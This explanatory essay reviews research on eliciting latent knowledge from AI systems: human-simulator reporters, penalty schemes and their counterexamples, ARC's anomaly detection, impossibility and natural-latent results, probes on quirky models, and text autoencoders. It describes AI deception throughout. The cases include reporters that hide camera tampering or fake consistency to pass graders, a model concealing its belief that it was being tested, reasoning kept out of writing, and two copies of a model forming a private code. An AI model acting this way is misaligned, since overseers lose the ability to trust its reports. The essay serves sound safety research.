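John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* begins with a person who ranks possible worlds from pictures. One world contains a genocide that the person is unlikely to notice in the pictures, so they rank it about as highly as a world without one, although they would much prefer the world without one. People care about things in their model of the world that pictures may not show, and an AI has to find what those things correspond to in its own model. Christiano and colleagues regard this as essentially the same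 problem as ontology identification.

The human simulator closely resembles an earlier example in Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. One user puts a strawberry on a pedestal, and another sees it and presses a button to label it. The developers want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the labels record only when somebody pressed the button. Christiano and colleagues read Yudkowsky as mainly worried about labelling errors, which a model of the person at the button would reproduce. They thought careful labelling might make these errors rare enough, but that training could produce a human simulator even from perfect data.

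### Why richer training data isn't enough

Christiano and colleagues first tried to rule out the human simulator with better data. One person could operate the vault, try to fool the others and then write down what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, but one that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, gets it right. The second reporter fails only when an attack depends on something no human understands.

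AI assistants could do science and teach people what they were missing. However, training an AI to discover and explain something may take far more resources than training one to predict it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a model that explains why a protein folds as it does. They want a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the original AI. Imitative generalization might need fewer resources, but as before, the beliefs it finds may not include diamonds.

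Christiano and colleagues call this difficulty ontology identification. They define it as the special case of ELK where the AI predicts by inference in a probabilistic model that somehow corresponds to the human's, and the main challenge is finding the correspondence. Other cases include a predictor that trains further models as it runs. They didn't know whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

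The report says Christiano came to the problem from a more alarming one, that training might produce a capable agent with its own goals. He looked for ways to learn what such an agent knows without creating it. But if the agent cares about something simple in its own terms, such as what its sensors show, even people who had its world model couldn't make good use of that model or tell whether the agent's plans were dangerous.

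### Five penalties and their counterexamples

Since the data can't distinguish the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would count more heavily against the human simulator during training. They found a possible counterexample to each of five ideas.

As in the Game of Life example, the direct translator may need longer definitions of human concepts as the predictor grows, for instance from a model of solid objects to one of molecules, atoms and fields. The human model stays the same size, so a complexity penalty may eventually favour the human simulator.

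Penalizing computation time could favor the direct translator, which can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, over the human simulator, which has to work out what a person would infer. But searching a predictor with 10^13 variables may take longer than making the human inferences if those in the training data are easy. Adding hard cases doesn't necessarily help, because an encrypted message could defeat both reporters. Christiano and colleagues thought a cleverly designed dataset might still make the penalty work.

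**Dependence on later results.** Penalising a reporter for using the predictor's later results should favour the direct translator, because the predictor works out that a robber takes the diamond before it works out the final video. The penalty can fail if the robber first rigs the camera so that nobody will ever notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal. A bad reporter can then answer "safe" as soon as the predictor has worked out what people will believe, before it has worked out whether the theft happens.

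Training could penalise reporters that work with many different predictors. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents videos in the same way, while a direct translator, like a dictionary for one language, gives nonsense with a different predictor. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense with any other. Storing the description adds little to the simulator if it is short, as when a few physical laws govern a huge number of atoms.

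Graders could check the reporter's answers for inconsistency across many situations. If the reporter mentions tampering only when people could detect it, the graders have reason to suspect that it is a human simulator. The counterexample is a reporter that also works out how to look consistent, and a numerical example shows what this would involve.

Suppose a robber intends to steal the diamond. Across some range of possible actions, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing looks wrong, so the diamond appears safe about 2% of the time. Some of these actions share a harmless-looking feature, X. For example, they might repeatedly read one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby memory. The AI understands this effect and gives tampering a 49% probability when X is present. People notice X but not its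 significance, so they still give tampering a 1% probability. When X is present, the AI therefore expects the diamond to appear safe 50% of the time, while people expect 2%.

The direct translator reports the AI's own probabilities of 49% for tampering and 1% for successful protection. The human simulator combines the AI's predicted videos with human explanations of them. Half the videos show a safe diamond, and a person who sees one considers tampering and successful protection equally likely. The human simulator therefore gives each a probability of 50% × 50% = 25%.

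If those two events were independent, both would happen in about 6% of cases. But either one is enough to explain the video, so a person who sees a safe diamond gives only about a 0.5% probability to both. Only half the videos show a safe diamond, so the overall figure is about 0.25%. (The report gives 0.5% as the overall figure, which doesn't change the argument.)

| When X is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
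|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Successful protection | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if independent | 0.49% | 6.25% |
| Both, as reported | 0.49% | 0.25% |

Graders could penalise a reporter whose answers make the two events coincide so rarely. The events may not actually be independent, since the vault might only have enough resources for one of them. Even so, the human simulator's answers will have the stronger negative correlation whenever the AI expects the diamond to appear safe more often than people do.

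A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by starting with the human's conclusions, finding the suspicious correlations and adjusting its probabilities to hide them. This requires information about whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will appear safe when X is present. The reporter could get this by running the full predictor many times, but that might take more computation than answering honestly. A model only twice the size of the human's might reveal the same errors. If the predictor is 10^12 times the size of the human's model, running this double-sized model repeatedly would still take much less computation than direct translation.

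The adjusted answers could even look more consistent than honest ones, because the reporter can add correlations in whichever direction the graders reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that every set of checks allows some false but consistent story, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. They consider this argument far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might still make honesty require much less computation.

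## Can an AI's own knowledge be told apart from its prediction of human answers?

Researchers can tell a model's own knowledge apart from its prediction of human answers when they have deliberately introduced the model's errors and the questions have known answers. It is far less clear that they could if a model's concepts differed from ours in the way Christiano feared.

### What Christiano expected in 2021

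In 2021 Christiano proposed an experiment to test whether a model's honesty carries over to questions of a kind it wasn't trained on. The experiment would use a language model that has read plenty of English and French but few translations. People who speak no French could train it to answer questions about French grammar and the meanings of words by checking its answers against a textbook and a dictionary. They couldn't check its answers about tone, such as whether a writer sounds angry or sad. The model must know something about tone, because it uses tone to predict the next word. After this training, bilingual speakers would grade its answers about tone.

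Christiano guessed that this simple version would fail. He was more hopeful about a version in which the trainers also rewarded plausible answers about tone. Someone who doesn't know French can still see that a dictionary definition doesn't answer a question about the writer's mood. Penalising such replies would leave only models that answer truthfully about tone or make up convincing answers, and training would already have made the model truthful about the other two subjects. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

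Christiano wanted only three to five categories because he thought real oversight would involve a few large jumps, between questions people can answer quickly, questions that take careful thought, questions that take a very thorough analysis, and questions people never get right. His main doubt about the French test was that honest answers about French resemble text the model has already read, while convincing nonsense does not. A model that plays StarCraft but has never read about the game would make a cleaner test.

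In a December report with colleagues, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK, the larger problem, can be solved in the worst case, meaning with a training method that works however the AI thinks. He gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would change the outlook. Whether ELK can be solved in the worst case is still an open question. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a new plan within the year, but it relied on a concept that nobody had defined, so whether the progress he forecast happened depends on what counts as major.

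### From "reasons" to anomaly detection

The new plan grew out of the approach that most excited Christiano and colleagues at the end of 2021, which was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. People believe, for example, that a diamond in the room at minute 10 will probably still be there at minute 11. A direct translator's answers fit this belief because something inside the predictor makes diamonds persist, perhaps a strong connection between the neurons for minute 10 and minute 11. A human simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that people would find consistent. If training could trace these reasons, it could penalise the human simulator, but Christiano and colleagues admitted that they had no good account of what a reason is.

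In November 2022 Christiano described the next version in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Developers collect cases where the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. They then look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings lead it to predict those pictures. The explanation might be that the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. Whenever the predictor later predicts that the camera will show a diamond, the developers check whether this explanation still holds. It doesn't hold if a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, since the picture then stays the same only because the robber matched it.

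The developers would get a warning without having to translate the predictor's concepts, so they wouldn't need the correspondence c. But they would need a definition of "explanation" that a computer could apply, and ARC didn't have one. The detector may also raise a false alarm when the diamond is safe for an unusual reason, such as the vault's AI defeating a new type of drill in a new way.

One toy test Christiano suggested uses a Game of Life grid of 100 by 100 cells, with sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75). In every training example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled between them. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. Christiano expected ordinary training to handle toy cases like this, since there is little reason for the human simulator to be easier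 to learn in them. Such tests would therefore show whether anomaly detection works at all, but not whether it works where honesty is the more complicated rule.

The idea has made little progress since. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly set it aside while it works on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights rather than from samples of its output.

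In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) announced that he was back as executive director. He still believes that explanations would let developers train a model on what causes a good-looking result, but he thinks the bottleneck is finding explanations at all. He considers it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them is tractable. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This doesn't revise his earlier 50% estimate that a worst-case solution exists, because one could exist without ARC finding it in time.

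### What feedback on answers cannot settle

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem and prove a limit on what feedback can achieve. They use causal influence diagrams, which are networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects and extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. They use one diagram for the real environment and another for the agent's beliefs about it.

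In the running example, an AI reads weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects all three measurements, but it is a latent variable, meaning that the developers have no direct record of it. Their feedback can't depend on it directly, although the AI may be able to infer it.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it gives the variable's real value. An answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

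P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

where P is the agent's own probability. A football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes may ignore their correct report and disallow a good goal. The decision is honest but untruthful. This definition asks only for a best guess, so an AI that thought there was a 49% chance of a hacked camera could honestly say that the cat is real.

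The first main result is encouraging. In suitable environments, a capable enough agent's best guess will always be correct if its observations are enough to settle the question. Honest answers are then the same as truthful ones, so developers who can recognise the truth can reward honesty by rewarding true answers.

The trouble comes when evaluators can't recognise the truth. Friedl and colleagues define an evaluation simulator as an agent that says whatever its evaluator believes, which makes it a more general version of the human simulator. They also define a robustly capable agent as one that acts optimally however the distribution of situations changes. They prove two results about such agents:

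- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training strategy that is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions may then produce an evaluation simulator.

The first result covers cases like the five mislabelled fake cats among 10,000 videos. The other could occur when an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of them right. The AI may still have learned to predict the engineer's judgment, in which case it will approve code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

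The impossibility result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training may go wrong, but not how likely that is. It also applies only to training that doesn't favour some equally capable agents over others. Training that favours short descriptions, or penalises something about the AI's internal workings, does favour some over others, and all five penalties in the ELK report are meant to have this effect. The theorem therefore confirms the starting point of the June post, that correct answers alone can't select the honest rule, but it doesn't show which rule real training tends to find.

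It also doesn't cover mismatched ontologies. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's model contains the same variables as the real environment, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. In Christiano's terms, c then matches every variable to itself and takes almost no bits to describe. By the June accounting, IntendedAnswer would be shorter than HumanAnswer, which would still have to include the human's world model. Friedl and colleagues note that a mismatch may make honesty hard even to define, since it isn't obvious what an honest answer would be about a variable that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

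Their results about capable agents' best guesses and about learnable mistakes hold for almost all environments with one decision and one reward, provided that the agent's answer affects only its reward. A SmartVault where people choose plans based on the AI's answers could break this condition.

### When a concept must carry over

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) address the question that Friedl and colleagues set aside. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

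Λ has to meet two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that Λ accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The other is redundancy, which means that either observable is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can learn it by measuring either one. Once we know the temperature, knowing the details of one portion doesn't help us predict those of the other.

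The proof starts from mediation, which Bob's variable must also satisfy. Any information that X₁ and X₂ share therefore has to pass through his variable. Λ can be worked out from either observable alone, so the two share it, and Bob's variable must determine it. Conversely, Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable. For his variable to determine Alice's concept in both cases, the concept must be recoverable from each observable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

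The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two batches have different majority results only about 2% of the time. The majority result is nearly redundant, so the coin's bias nearly determines it.

For Christiano's problem, let Alice be the human, Bob the AI, and X₁ and X₂ the views from two cameras. If either view reveals whether there is a cat, and the cat accounts for everything the views have in common, the AI's hidden variables must determine whether there is a cat, so at least this part of c exists. But a person who can interpret either view will then also get the answer right. HumanAnswer and IntendedAnswer therefore agree, and the guarantee is strongest in the cases where we least need to tell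 them apart.

Hacking both cameras breaks redundancy, because neither view reveals the truth. The approximate theorem still applies if this is rare, but its tolerance is averaged over all videos. If five of 10,000 videos are fake, the average uncertainty about the cat after seeing one view is about 0.006 bits, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. A translation could meet such a standard and still be wrong about all five fakes. The theorem also assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, but the human and the AI in the hacked-camera example make different ones. Even when the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, it doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

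### Models with planted errors

Experimenters have mostly studied cases where they already know the truth. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They built 12 datasets with known answers, including simple arithmetic. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the Alice prompts and tested them on the Bob prompts.

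The researchers scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true answers above false ones. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's performance with Alice and with Bob, and 75% on questions harder than those in the probe's training data. The model still represented the right answer when it gave the wrong one, and the probe could often find it.

A probe that reported what Bob would say would fail this test, but one that reported what a competent person would say could pass, because competent people can answer the questions. The experiment therefore distinguishes a model's knowledge from one particular set of human errors, but not from good human judgment.

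Mallen and colleagues also tried anomaly detection. Their detector gave an untruthful case a higher anomaly score than a truthful one about 95% of the time. A broader study from April 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, compared many kinds of detector. Some distinguished the cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The study concluded that the technique might be useful when little is at stake but needs to improve before anyone relies on it when the stakes are higher.

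*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), studies a case closer to the hacked camera. Its four text datasets describe situations with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. In some cases every measurement is positive because the outcome happened, and in others because something interfered with the measurements. The researchers knew which cases were which but withheld this from the detection methods. Their methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but fell short of the best possible score. A reporter that simulated a person who trusts the measurements would fail, since it would call every tampered case genuine. But people can understand these situations once they know about the tampering, so a reporter that simulated a better-informed person could still pass.

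### Putting a model's activity into words

More recent tools produce sentences rather than a yes or no. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to study. One copy learns to describe in words an activation, a list of numbers that represents the model's internal state at some point. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply a correct description.

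The researchers tested this on three of Anthropic's Claude models and found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Some mentioned facts about the user, such as occupation, that the model could infer from the conversation. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers had no record of the model's actual thoughts to compare with the descriptions, so they checked such findings with independent methods. They also used a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a model that its developers have deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those using the baseline methods.

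This training goal treats a human simulator differently than the question-answering scheme in the June post does. Suppose the activation encodes that a camera has been hacked. A description of what a person would believe omits this fact, so the reconstruction should be slightly worse. The penalty may be tiny, though, if the fact accounts for only a small part of the activation. The two copies could also develop a private code in which, say, "the diamond glitters" means that the diamond is fake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training explicitly rewards descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret.

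Anthropic already uses tools of this general kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that the company's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain everything in a network to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now uses such translations as the basis for monitoring its deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

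One reason for the shift is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. When developers can't learn what a model knows from its written reasoning, they have to examine its internals.

### Do models think in our concepts?

In all of these experiments, researchers looked for things they could already name, such as a correct sum, a tampered measurement or a belief about being tested. They need such cases to score the results. But Christiano's argument depends on c being more complicated than the human's world model, and a concept that a simple probe can find has a short translation. Success in these experiments shows that honesty is achievable when translation is easy, but it is little evidence about a model whose internal categories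 match none of ours, even if people could check its final answers.

Optimists think such models are unlikely. Wentworth and Lorell argue that babies must already have roughly the right concepts, because they learn new words from a handful of examples. Researchers also find many familiar concepts inside neural networks, and can often combine parts of separately trained networks, which suggests that different systems come to represent the world in similar ways.

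In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues, as a working hypothesis, that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, which Cammarata attributes to fixable design problems. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If this holds generally, c may be fairly simple, and Christiano's simplicity argument would be much weaker.

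Christiano and colleagues took the sceptical view in 2021. They could recognise some of the structure inside large language models but not most of it. They thought that some of the models' computation might have no short explanation, and that models might become harder to understand as they surpassed human abilities. In 2026 Christiano still described a current model, GPT-5.6, as a black box, and said that nobody can predict from its workings how often it will solve simple maths problems. This is compatible with Cammarata's claim, since someone could understand what each neuron responds to without knowing how billions of them combine to solve a problem.

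Some of the difficulty would remain even if the AI and humans shared concepts. A network might have one neuron for "there is a diamond" and another for "a human thinks there is a diamond", and the two would behave alike on ordinary examples. Christiano and colleagues thought researchers might be able to tell them apart by their connections to other neurons. They were more worried about concepts spread across the network in a complicated way, because a reporter could then make up the structure researchers were looking for.
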